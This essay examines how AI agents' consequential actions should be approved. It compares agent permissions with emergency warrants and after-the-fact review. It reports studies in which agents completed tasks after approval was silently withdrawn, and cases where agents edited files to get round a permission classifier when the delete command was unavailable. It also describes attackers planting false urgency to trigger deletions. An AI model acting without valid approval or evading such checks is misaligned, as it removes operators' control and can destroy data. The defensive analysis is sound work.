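At 14:20 the first condition fails and the server refuses. The server has to check and install in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. If it checked at 14:14 and installed at 14:16, it would repeat the agent's mistake with a shorter gap, because the conditions could still change in between.

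A single approval must meet all five conditions. For example, one manager might approve build 41 with version 7 of the price list, which then changes to version 8. A second manager might approve the build with version 8 but later withdraw that approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find that an approval is in force (the first manager's) and that someone approved the current prices (the second manager did), even though no approval in force covers the build with the current prices.

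If two managers have separately approved exactly the same installation, however, Santos-Grueiro's design lets it proceed after one withdraws approval. This is sensible if the first manager has changed jobs, but dangerous if that manager has found a pricing error that the second has not heard about. A company that wants one objection to stop the work should make the absence of objections a required condition.

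Santos-Grueiro tested how agents behave without this protection. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, someone withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often the agent then completed the task without permission.

| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
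|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. The three stronger models nearly always respected a withdrawal when they were notified of it. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked whether permission had been withdrawn, in 34 of 36 runs. A status tool therefore gives little protection if the agent has to decide to use it, and no notice helps if the manager withdraws permission after the agent's last check.

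In another test, agents fixed bugs in real software and then published the result. When the publishing service did not check for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs where someone had silently withdrawn the approval. When the service did check, no publication with withdrawn approval reached the live system, and all 12 properly approved ones did. After a silent withdrawal, the agents usually went on to publish to a test site, which their instructions allowed and for which they had separate permission. A refusal therefore need not end the work if the agent has an approved alternative.

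The result of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because the service enforced the same rule that the study used to count violations. Santos-Grueiro's measurement of the delay is more informative. With one service holding the approvals and another making the change, the program added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program enforcing the same policy.

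When one service holds the approvals and another carries out the action, the first issues a reservation, a single-use permission for that exact action that expires quickly, and the second uses it up as it acts. A manager who withdraws approval after the reservation is issued cannot recall it, so it should last only as long as the machines need to complete the action. With 16 programs working at once on separate targets across two cloud computers, about 97% of actions finished within a tenth of a second, and all finished within three tenths. Police need days to organise a search, but an agent that is ready to act rarely needs its permission to last that long.

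### Receipts and payment mandates

A company may later have to prove what somebody approved. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a signed receipt for this purpose. The approver signs a digest of the exact action with a key that the company running the approval service does not hold. The receipt can be used only once and expires at a set time, which is 15 minutes after issue in the paper's example of a $2.4 million transfer. An auditor can check the signature without relying on the company's records.

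Schrock wrote the proposal for a company that develops this system. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit, and not an adopted standard. The receipt shows that someone used a particular key, but linking that key to a named person depends on a separate directory. An auditor working offline also cannot tell whether anyone has since revoked the approval.

Some payment systems use signed mandates much like these receipts. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as Kodathala and colleagues describe it, a shopper sees the contents of a basket on a trusted screen and signs a mandate for that purchase. For purchases made while the shopper is away, an open mandate sets limits that the agent must obey. Mastercard has a similar system. A valid signature doesn't prove that the shopper understood the limits, or that a purchase within them was what the shopper wanted.

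### Can permissions be both narrow and rare?

Narrow permissions increase the number of requests. If an approval covers one exact action for 15 minutes, an agent that performs 40 actions may need 40 approvals, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Many of the broad rules in Claude Code probably began as a way to avoid repeated requests. Insisting on narrow permissions could therefore leave a company with broad ones in practice.

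The company can reduce this problem by requiring permission only for consequential actions. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks under every design that tied approval to an exact action, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. But these were short tasks with simulated approvers, and a day-long project would need more requests.

Approving a whole plan is a better answer for long projects. Suppose an agent is moving the bookings to a new server. It could ask once for permission to copy three named tables, switch the site to the new server if the record counts match, and delete the old copy after seven days without errors. One approval would cover the project, but the program could still block any action outside the plan. Users also seem to examine plans more critically than single commands.

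A plan works only if it settles the important choices in advance. American courts are considering this problem in the case of Okello Chatrie, described in the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). After a robbery, police obtained a warrant for location records of phones within 150 metres of a credit union. The warrant described a process in which Google would give the police, at each step, more information about fewer people. But the police and Google chose those people as they went along, without returning to a judge.

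The US Supreme Court held in June 2026 that this was a search, but left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was particular enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it was not, because no judge supervised the narrowing. A federal appeals court had called such warrants "general warrants categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment" in a separate case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An agent's plan to "identify unused databases and delete them" has the same defect, because the reviewer approves only a procedure and the agent then chooses which databases to delete. The agent should identify the databases first, then request permission to delete those specific databases.

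Plans also complicate the check at the moment of action, because each step changes the facts for the next. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, someone had approved two changes to the same record together, and all five models grouped them. The first change gave the record a new version number, so the protected system refused the second as out of date. The permission for a plan should therefore list the changes that the plan's own steps will cause, so that the program refuses a later step only when something else has changed.

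Some work is too unpredictable to plan in detail. An agent looking for the cause of a fault cannot list its commands in advance, and a plan that allows it to "fix whatever is wrong" is another general permission. But most of the search is reading files and running harmless tests, which need no approval. The agent can ask for permission when it has found the fault and knows exactly what it wants to change.

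## Emergencies: acting first and seeking approval afterwards

An agent that finds a fault at three in the morning may have a specific change ready but nobody awake to approve it. If the fault costs customers money every minute, waiting for permission also does harm.

The law deals with emergencies in two main ways. Sometimes the person on the spot decides there is an emergency, acts, and defends the decision later if anyone challenges it. American police enter homes and doctors treat unconscious patients on this basis. In other cases, an official may start without a judge's approval but must seek it by a deadline, an arrangement governments use mainly for surveillance.

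### When the person on the spot decides

American police normally need a warrant to enter a home, but courts make exceptions for exigent circumstances. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013) lists the usual ones: helping an injured person, chasing a fleeing suspect, fighting a fire and stopping someone from destroying evidence. In each, there is "compelling need for official action and no time to secure a warrant."

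In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), officers who had come about a noisy party looked through a kitchen window and saw a teenager punch an adult, who spat blood into the sink. The officers went in and stopped the fight. The Supreme Court unanimously approved the entry because the officers had an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside was seriously injured or about to be.

In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to a much less clear situation. William Case told his former girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a pop and then silence, and called the police. Through the windows the officers saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note, and nobody answered when they shouted. They also knew that Case had once seemed to try to provoke police into shooting him. About 40 minutes after arriving, they went in.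 Case, who was hiding in a bedroom closet, threw open its curtain while holding a dark object, and an officer shot him in the abdomen. He recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting an officer.

Case argued that the police needed probable cause to believe he was in danger. The court unanimously disagreed, because probable cause is a standard for criminal investigations. It added that officers who enter to give aid may not search further than the emergency and their own safety require. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that the arrival of armed police can create the danger they came to prevent. She wrote that in some cases officers should first try phoning the person or calling in a negotiator.

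An officer could perhaps have reached a judge by phone in those 40 minutes, but the federal rule on search warrants has no category for entering a home to help a man who may be bleeding in his bedroom. Some emergency exceptions exist because nobody has the power to give permission, even when there is time to ask. A company can avoid this problem by giving someone, in advance, the power to approve its agents' actions in an emergency.

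Doctors also judge emergencies for themselves. In England and Wales, the best-interests rule lets them treat patients who cannot consent. While a court is deciding a dispute, the Mental Capacity Act still allows them to give life-sustaining treatment or prevent a serious deterioration in the patient's condition.

An emergency does not let a doctor ignore a refusal, however. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a car crash, although a nurse had found a card in her purse refusing transfusions on religious grounds. He may well have saved her life, but the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against him. Likewise, an emergency can justify an agent acting when nobody has answered its request for approval, but not when someone has refused it.

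### Starting first and asking by a deadline

American intelligence agencies normally need a court order before they tap a suspected foreign agent's phone in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General may authorise the tap first. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the Attorney General must reasonably conclude that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would still justify one. A judge must be told at the time, and the formal application must follow as soon as practicable and within seven days.

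In the United Kingdom, a minister or police chief can issue an urgent warrant without the judicial commissioner's approval that the double lock normally requires. For interception, *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 24* (2016) then requires a commissioner to decide by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. A warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could run for a week before that deadline.

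The rule for hacking is the same, although the official text of *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 109* (2016) shows both "third" and "ninth". The longer limit, "ninth", was a temporary pandemic measure. IPCO's *Coronavirus Act 2020* explains that the measure also extended the life of an urgent warrant from five working days to 12. The regulations had to expire within a year.

Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act contains a similar rule for live facial recognition by police in public places. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In a justified case of urgency, the police may start without authorisation if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. The rule governs police officers who use an AI system, not AI agents acting on their own.

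| Power | Who may start | Time limit | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign-intelligence surveillance | Attorney General | Application within 7 days, and surveillance ends then without an order | Stop, with a near-total ban on using information about Americans |
| UK urgent hacking warrant | Minister or police chief | Judge decides by the end of the third working day after issue | Stop as soon as practicable, and the judge may order destruction |
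| Live facial recognition by police in the EU | Police | Request within 24 hours | Stop at once and delete the data and results |

The EU's 24-hour limit applies only to the request, so it is less strict than it looks. Article 5(3) sets no deadline for the judge or authority to answer, and the cameras could run for longer than 24 hours unless national law sets a limit. The British deadline applies to the judge's decision, which is better for the person under surveillance.

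Emergency time limits also tend to get longer. The American limit was originally 24 hours. Congress raised it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008, where it has stayed. The British extension, by contrast, had an end date from the start.

Urgent warrants are fairly common. In 2024, according to IPCO, 264 of 3,058 interception warrants (about 9%) and 565 of 3,028 hacking warrants (about 19%) were urgent. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) counted only 80 urgent interception warrants out of 3,059, including cases with a credible threat to life in the next 24 hours or a large delivery of drugs expected within a day. But judges did not have to approve warrants under that earlier system, so "urgent" meant something different, and the rise does not prove that officials now declare emergencies more freely.

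### What a late refusal can achieve

The main objection to seeking approval afterwards has five steps:

1. A reviewer who refuses once an act has begun can stop the rest of it, order the actor to discard what it produced, or have someone penalised.
2. Stopping the act prevents harm only if some of the harm is still to come.
3. Discarding the results prevents harm only if the harm would come from using them.
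4. Once an irreversible act is complete, its main harm has already happened and does not depend on any later use.
5. A late refusal therefore cannot protect the person whom a completed irreversible act has harmed, although a penalty may protect others by deterring the next actor.

If this is right, approval afterwards is weakest for exactly the acts that most need approval beforehand.

Surveillance is the easiest case for late approval. If the Attorney General authorises a phone tap on Monday and a judge refuses the application on Friday, the agency has to stop listening. The government may not introduce what it heard, or any evidence derived from it, in court. It may not otherwise use information about Americans without their consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. Much of the harm of surveillance comes from what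 officials do with the information, so these rules prevent a good deal of it, although the officials still know what they heard. The Attorney General, who authorised the tap, is also responsible for checking that officials obey the ban.

British law gives less protection after a refusal. *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 110* (2016) allows, but does not require, a commissioner who rejects an urgent hacking warrant to order the destruction of material obtained under it. Anything officers did under the warrant before it lapsed remains lawful. The commissioner can also authorise more hacking so that officers can end the operation, since removing software from a suspect's phone may require breaking into it again. A company should likewise check that an agent can safely stop a task partway through before relying on a later review to halt it.

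Refusing approval afterwards does much less when police have already forced their way into a home. If the judges had ruled for Case, they could have excluded the evidence police found in his house, but they could not have undone the gunshot wound. Excluding evidence also does nothing for people who never face charges. If officers break down a family's door and find the house empty, a ruling against the officers a year later does not restore the family's privacy.

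A deadline for review protects a patient only if it falls before the harm becomes permanent. After doctors stop tube feeding, a patient often lives for about two weeks, so a judge who ruled within three days could still order them to restart it. But a patient taken off a ventilator may die within minutes. In practice, emergency powers in medicine let doctors start or continue treatment while a court decides, but do not give them a quicker way to end it.

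### Dutch euthanasia: reviewing an act nobody can undo

The Netherlands nevertheless relies heavily on later review for euthanasia, which is irreversible. Under a law in force since 2002, a doctor may end a patient's life at the patient's request without prior approval from a court or committee. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. At least one independent doctor must also see the patient and give a written, non-binding opinion.

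After the death, the doctor reports it to the municipal pathologist, who sends the file to a regional review committee that includes a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist. If the committee finds that the doctor did not meet the legal criteria, it informs the prosecutors and the health inspectorate.

The committees received 9,958 notifications in 2024, about 10% more than the year before. They found that doctors had failed to meet the criteria in six cases, or about one in 1,660. Prosecution is rarer still. The first doctor to stand trial under the law had put a sedative in the coffee of a woman with advanced dementia without telling her, then ended her life on the basis of a request she had written earlier. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019.

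The low number of adverse findings could mean that doctors follow the rules carefully because they know a committee will read every file, or that committees are reluctant to condemn a colleague's decision when nothing can change the outcome. The count also leaves out deaths that doctors do not report. A national study estimated that doctors reported about 81% of cases in 2015.

Reviewing these cases afterwards gives the committee a complete record, including how the patient died, and spares a patient in severe pain from waiting for a hearing. But the Dutch system does not refute the argument about late refusals, because it relies on the independent doctor to protect the patient in each case and on the committee to protect later patients.

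Reviewing agents' acts afterwards would have some advantages over the Dutch system. An agent's software can record every act automatically, so reporting need not depend on the agent. If a reviewer finds a mistake, the company can change the instructions or permissions of every copy of the agent that afternoon, whereas a Dutch committee has to influence thousands of separate doctors. But unlike a doctor, an agent has no career to lose, and the customers whose records it deletes usually have not asked for the act, as the Dutch patient has. The check beforehand therefore matters more for an agent's irreversible acts, and it should be binding.

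### Holding actions and final ones

A holding action stops things from getting worse and leaves the main decision open. For example, an agent can pause a payment, isolate a server from the network or copy a file before anyone changes it. An agent that takes a final action, such as deleting the file, has made the main decision.

Police use holding actions too. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), officers had good reason to think that a man had hidden marijuana in his trailer. They stopped him from going back inside alone for about two hours while a colleague got a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld this temporary restriction, which left the decision about whether to search the trailer to a judge.

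Suppose an agent notices at three in the morning that an old bookings database is sending customer records to an unknown address. It thinks there is a 90% chance that someone is stealing them, and nobody answers its messages. The table applies the earlier threshold, Lw / (Lw + Ld), to invented losses.

| Proposed action | Lw, loss from wrongly acting | Ld, loss from wrongly not acting | Probability needed |
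|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the database at once | $160,000 | $40,000 | 0.80 |
| Disconnect it from the network | $2,000 | $40,000 | 0.05 |
| Delete it after disconnecting it | $160,000 | $1,000 | 0.994 |

An agent that considered only deletion would go ahead, because 90% is more than 80%. But disconnecting the database also stops the theft, and is worth doing even if the agent is only 5% sure. Once the database is offline, waiting a few more hours does little harm, so deletion again needs near certainty and can wait for a person. The emergency therefore justifies only the disconnection, and an agent should have to show that no holding action would work before anyone treats a final action as urgent.

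A company can list the holding actions that its agent may take without prior approval, and limit each one. For example, it might let the agent disconnect any server except those that run the payment system, and hold any payment for up to four hours. The agent should tell a person at once, just as the American rule requires that a judge be told at once.

Holding actions can also cause harm. An agent that pauses a payroll on a Friday may leave employees without money for the weekend, and copying customer records creates another place from which they can leak. Even a pause can cause an irreversible loss, for example if an agent holds a bid until after an auction closes.

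A holding action also needs a deadline, because a server that stays offline for a month may lose the company as many customers as a deletion would. American emergency surveillance ends after seven days without a court order. The same default would be dangerous for the bookings database, because reconnecting it automatically might let the thief back in. If nobody has ruled on a disconnection by the deadline, the program should escalate it like any other unanswered request.

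### Who declares the emergency

If an agent can skip approval by marking a request as urgent, it will probably do so too often. People also overuse urgent labels. IPCO handles most requests for communications data, such as records of who phoned whom, and applicants grade the urgency of their own requests. The top grade that its staff consider, "Priority 2", is for urgent operational needs and brings an answer within six working hours. Its share of applications more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. Inspectors found that some public authorities were misusing the grade, and the extra work delayed routine requests. After IPCO raised this with the authorities and police leaders, the share fell to 18% by November.

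These applicants still had to wait for approval. A label that let them act before approval would be more tempting to use. Therefore, only a few senior officials can declare emergencies for surveillance, and they have to answer for their decisions.

Fraudsters also often create false urgency. A web page or email could tell an agent that hackers will publish the company's data in ten minutes unless it deletes a certain folder. If the agent believes this and is allowed to act without prior approval in an emergency, the attacker can get the folder deleted without breaking into anything.

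The agent should be free to raise an alarm, but a separate program or person should confirm the emergency before the agent gains any extra power. A simple program can do this when the emergency has a measurable sign, such as outgoing traffic at ten times its usual level or a disk that is 99% full. Otherwise, an on-call engineer should decide. The company should also count how often agents claim an emergency and how often a later reviewer agrees, because IPCO noticed its problem from a rising share of urgent requests.

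### Urgency that the agent caused

In *Kentucky v. King*, a 2011 U.S. Supreme Court case, police followed a suspected drug dealer into an apartment building and lost sight of him. They smelled marijuana outside one of two doors, banged on it and shouted that they were the police. They heard movement inside, concluded that people were about to destroy evidence, and kicked the door in. They found drugs, but the man they were chasing was in the other apartment.

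The people inside probably would not have destroyed anything if the police had not knocked. Kentucky's highest court held that officers cannot rely on an emergency if they should have foreseen that they would cause it. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one, holding that the emergency exception applies unless the police created the emergency by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to. People who destroy drugs nearly always do so because they fear the police, so a stricter rule would leave little of the exception. The court also rejected a test based on whether the officers had acted in bad faith. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought the police had time to get a warrant before they knocked.

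The *King* rule would be too permissive for an agent. Suppose an agent has permission to switch off an old booking system but not to delete anything. It switches the system off at two in the morning, finds that the new one won't start because the disk is full, and declares that it must delete old records before customers wake up. It has broken no rule, so under *King* it could rely on the emergency to act without approval. But it could have checked the disk before it began and asked during the day for permission to delete the records.

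The foreseeability test that the court rejected works better for agents than for police. Courts struggle to establish afterwards what officers should have expected when they knocked, but an agent's log shows what information it had and when. The program can also require the agent to list what might go wrong before it starts a task. Without this test, an agent that benefits from emergencies could learn to leave difficult requests until the last minute, because more of them would then go through.

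An agent that has caused a real emergency by planning badly should still be able to take a holding action, such as switching the old system back on, because customers should not suffer for its mistake. It should not gain the power to do anything irreversible, and a reviewer should record the incident as a failure even if it ends well.

### How faster approval shrinks the exception

An emergency exception is needed only when approval would come too late, so it should become narrower as approval becomes faster. This point was decisive in *McNeely*. A Missouri officer stopped Tyler McNeely for speeding at about 2:08 in the morning, arrested him for drunk driving and took him to a hospital. McNeely refused a blood test. The officer ordered one anyway, without trying to get a warrant, and a technician took the sample at about 2:35.

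Missouri argued that every drunk-driving case is an emergency because the body steadily removes alcohol from the blood. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because alcohol disappears gradually and fairly predictably, whereas a suspect can flush drugs down a toilet in seconds. Officers must get a warrant if they can reasonably do so without seriously weakening the blood test. The Court considered faster ways to get warrants, including by phone, relevant to whether an emergency exists, but noted that a judge may still be unavailable late at night (opinion excerpted in Indiana Courts, 2013).

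Chief Justice John Roberts complained that a police officer who read the decision would have "no idea" what the Constitution required (quoted in Michigan State University's *Kentucky v. King (2011)*). He preferred a simpler rule that the police must seek a warrant if they have time to get one before the blood can be drawn.

Software can apply a rule like his quite easily by comparing reviewers' usual response time with the time left before the harm starts. Suppose a company's agents report 100 real emergencies a year at night. In ten, the damage would begin within 15 minutes, and in the other 90, later but before morning. If reviewers answer only in the morning, all 100 need an exception. An on-call engineer who always answers within 15 minutes would reduce that to ten. Paying for one may be worth it to avoid having an agent act alone 90 more times.

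### Drastic action and the cost of waiting

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models is cautious about models acting alone. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, the constitution favours raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part over drastic action on its own. It tells Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. It also recommends particular care just before a destructive action, when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

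Anthropic's reasons mostly concern the limited information available to a model. Claude may lack the wider context of a task and often cannot check a claim or consult a colleague before it acts. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Because many copies run at once, they may repeat the same mistake in many places. These are also reasons to doubt an agent that declares its own emergency.

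Under the constitution, Claude should give basic safety information or refer a person to the emergency services when life is at risk, even if the company using the model has restricted it to other subjects. But the constitution's absolute prohibitions limit only what Claude itself may do and do not oblige it to prevent others from causing the same harm. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but this does not authorise it to do whatever might stop one.

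The obvious objection is that people can also die while an agent waits for approval. Imagine an agent that monitors patients at night and sees that a pump is giving one of them a fatal dose. It alerts the nurses, and nobody comes. If the agent is able to stop the pump but has no permission to, the patient could die because of a rule against acting alone. Anthropic openly accepts a version of this drawback, acknowledging in its constitution that a model that never goes against human oversight will not do so even where that would be right.

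Much of this conflict disappears if people decide in advance what the agent may do. Some insulin pumps already stop delivering insulin automatically when the patient's blood sugar falls too low. Engineers tested that response, regulators reviewed it, and the patient's doctor can explain it before the patient uses the pump. The pump acts alone at night, but only within limits people set when they had time to think. For other drugs, such as one that maintains a patient's blood pressure, stopping the pump could be fatal, so the hospital has to decide in advance for each drug.

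Advance permission cannot cover an emergency that nobody imagined, so a cautious agent will sometimes allow a death that it could have prevented. The argument for accepting this is that agents with a general power to act in emergencies would do more harm through false alarms, deception and repeated mistakes than they would prevent. This may be true of current agents, but it depends on how well they judge emergencies, which can change. A hospital or company can test an agent's judgement with drills that simulate emergencies and record what it would have done. If the agent repeatedly recognises the real emergencies and ignores the false ones, the hospital or company has good reason to expand the list of holding actions that the agent may take without approval.

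## Whether reviewers look before they approve

An on-call engineer who answers every request within 15 minutes adds no protection if he or she approves them without reading them. The log records only the approval, so it looks the same whether or not the engineer read the request. Two large studies, one of judges and one of programmers, are the best evidence of how closely reviewers look before they approve.

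### Three minutes for a warrant

Police in Utah apply for almost all their search warrants through an online system. The judge on duty receives an alert, opens the officer's affidavit, and approves or refuses the application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined 33,465 applications from more than 3,200 officers between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved just over 93% at the first attempt and 98% in the end.

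Utah's warrant system records, to the second, when a judge opens an affidavit and when the judge decides. Records in other states usually show only when the officer applied and when the answer came, so they don't separate reading time from waiting time. In Utah the median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Refusals took a median of almost seven minutes, so judges seem to expect to approve applications and to slow down only when something looks wrong. Actual reading times were probably shorter, because the recorded times include time the judge spent preparing the warrant or taking a phone call.

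Judges who heard the early results objected that many applications are simple. The usual example is a blood test for a suspected drunk driver, where the affidavits differ little except in names and places. The researchers therefore recalculated the median without the kinds of application that might need less time.

| Approved applications included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
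| Drunk-driving cases only | 1 min 58 s |
| All except drunk-driving cases | 3 min 11 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |
| Without near-copies of other affidavits | 2 min 39 s |

Drunk-driving cases were quicker, but leaving them out added only 21 seconds to the median.

The typical approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges may read faster, and they can skip standard passages such as the officer's account of their training. The researchers used software to pick out the facts of each case, which had a median length of 465 words. A judge reading at an ordinary speed could read those in two minutes. The median review was therefore long enough to read the facts of a typical case but not the whole affidavit.

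Judges should still have spent longer on longer affidavits, but they hardly did. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading". The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a few affidavits that judges left open for hours can hide a real pattern in the rest. After adjusting for the judge, the district and the type of case, the researchers found that judges spent about one more minute for every extra 600 words, which is roughly skimming speed. They concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the affidavits they approved.

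Some judges looked much harder than others. In one district the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, and across the state some approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%. Part of this variation may come from disagreement about the law. In a 1982 survey of 166 judges, estimates of the certainty required for probable cause ranged from 10% to 90%. The researchers had not expected former prosecutors to be less likely than other judges to approve applications, but they were, possibly because they had worked on applications themselves and knew the weak points. The data cannot confirm this explanation.

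Judges were just as quick before the online system existed. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and others, who watched 84 warrant proceedings in person. The median proceeding took two minutes and 12 seconds, and judges decided 65% of the applications within about two and a half minutes. The sample was small, but those judges took less time than the judges in Utah even though they could question the officer face to face.

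### What the judges missed

Speed would matter little if the decisions were right. The researchers read a random sample of 231 approved applications and thought most met the legal standard, but found several doubtful. In one, officers had stopped a car and found a stolen gun under the passenger's seat. They asked for DNA samples from two suspects without explaining what the DNA would prove, and the judge approved the request. In another, police had traced an illegal video to one person's internet account, and the judge let them search everyone who lived at the address.

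The researchers also read 40 of the 1,863 applications that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. These affidavits were about as long as the others. One used nearly 2,700 words to justify a night-time search without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute.

Another approval took 39 seconds. The officer had apparently put the details in the wrong boxes, and the resulting warrant let police seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". It listed no owner or address, so read literally it covered any phone matching that description. The mistake resembles the one in *Groh*, where a description of a house filled the space meant for a list of weapons. The error probably did no harm, but a judge who had read the warrant would have noticed it.

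These examples show that errors get through, but the researchers do not estimate how often. They had no text for refused applications, which the state soon deletes. Nobody knows how many of the 33,465 applications deserved approval, or how long a proper review should take. Some judges reported that the system had logged them out partway through a review. If the clock restarted when they returned, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this but say their copy of the data would probably not reveal it.

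The Utah courts reject the study's conclusions. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the courts told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, but the researchers did not make the suggested corrections. The courts' own data give an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. Their statement did not specify the errors, so this part of the dispute is hard to judge.

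The gap between 12 minutes and three is smaller than it looks, because 12 is a mean and three is a median. The courts' figure could be correct even if most reviews were very short. A judge who reviews nine warrants in two minutes each and then leaves a tenth open for 102 minutes during a meeting has a mean of 12 minutes and a median of two. The researchers' mean was nine minutes, after they removed 17 reviews that had supposedly lasted more than 60 hours. Using earlier Utah data, the Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported an average of about eight minutes, although judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three.

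The researchers do not blame the judges personally. A Utah judge on warrant duty also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, often late at night. A reviewer of the study on Jotwell, a site where scholars discuss recent legal research, suggests other states probably have similar problems.

### Programmers and dangerous commands

A programmer who supervises a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts that ask about a single action, but reject 39% of the prompts that present a whole plan.

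Most of the single actions were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran a trial in which it knew the right answer. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without running the command. The company then gave the same commands to its action classifier.

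| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

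The testers were also least useful where the classifier failed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands seem to be hard for both. Having a person read every prompt as well would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

These figures have several limitations. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so a programmer protecting a real project might look harder. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have worked differently from the others, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

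Anthropic sells the classifier, and for this trial it did not report how many harmless commands the human reviewers or the classifier refused. That omission matters because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the classifier's score was more than six times the human one, and these limits seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode, but the gap appeared at every level of severity the company checked.

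### When the instruction is ambiguous

Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest to catch. An action is harder to judge when the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test files, and the agent finds some that are two weeks old and belong to a colleague. Deleting them might be what the user meant or a serious mistake.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier on tasks of this type. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests about running computer systems. Each leaves open which items the user means, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while working on these requests, and the researchers compared the system's decision on each action with the right answer.

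Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the program allows without consulting the classifier. When an agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited a file to get the same result. In tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files, the miss rate was 93%.

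The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did examine. It allowed 70% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. It was therefore about as likely to block an acceptable action as an unacceptable one, so on these tasks a block gave almost no information about whether an action was acceptable.

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. They published it in April 2026, before Anthropic improved the classifier, and a later version may do better. They did not test people on the same tasks, so the benchmark does not show that a human reviewer would have caught more. It does show that the 89% rate applies to obvious dangers, not to everything an agent might do.

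### Why an approval rate proves little

A high approval rate alone cannot show that reviewers are not looking, though people often cite it as proof. The table assumes that reviewers never refuse a good request. The first two rows, in which 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, compare a reviewer as careless as Anthropic's testers with one as good as its classifier. The third row gives the careless reviewer a set with more bad requests.

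| Bad requests in 1,000 | Share of bad requests caught | Bad requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.6% | 17 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 89% | 2 | 98.2% |
| 131 | 13.6% | 113 | 98.2% |

In the first two rows, the approval rates of the careful and careless reviewers differ by only 1.5 percentage points, but the careless reviewer lets through about eight times as much harm. In the last two rows, both reviewers approve 98.2% of requests, but one has let through two bad requests and the other 113, so a company that saw only the approval rate could not tell which reviewer it had.

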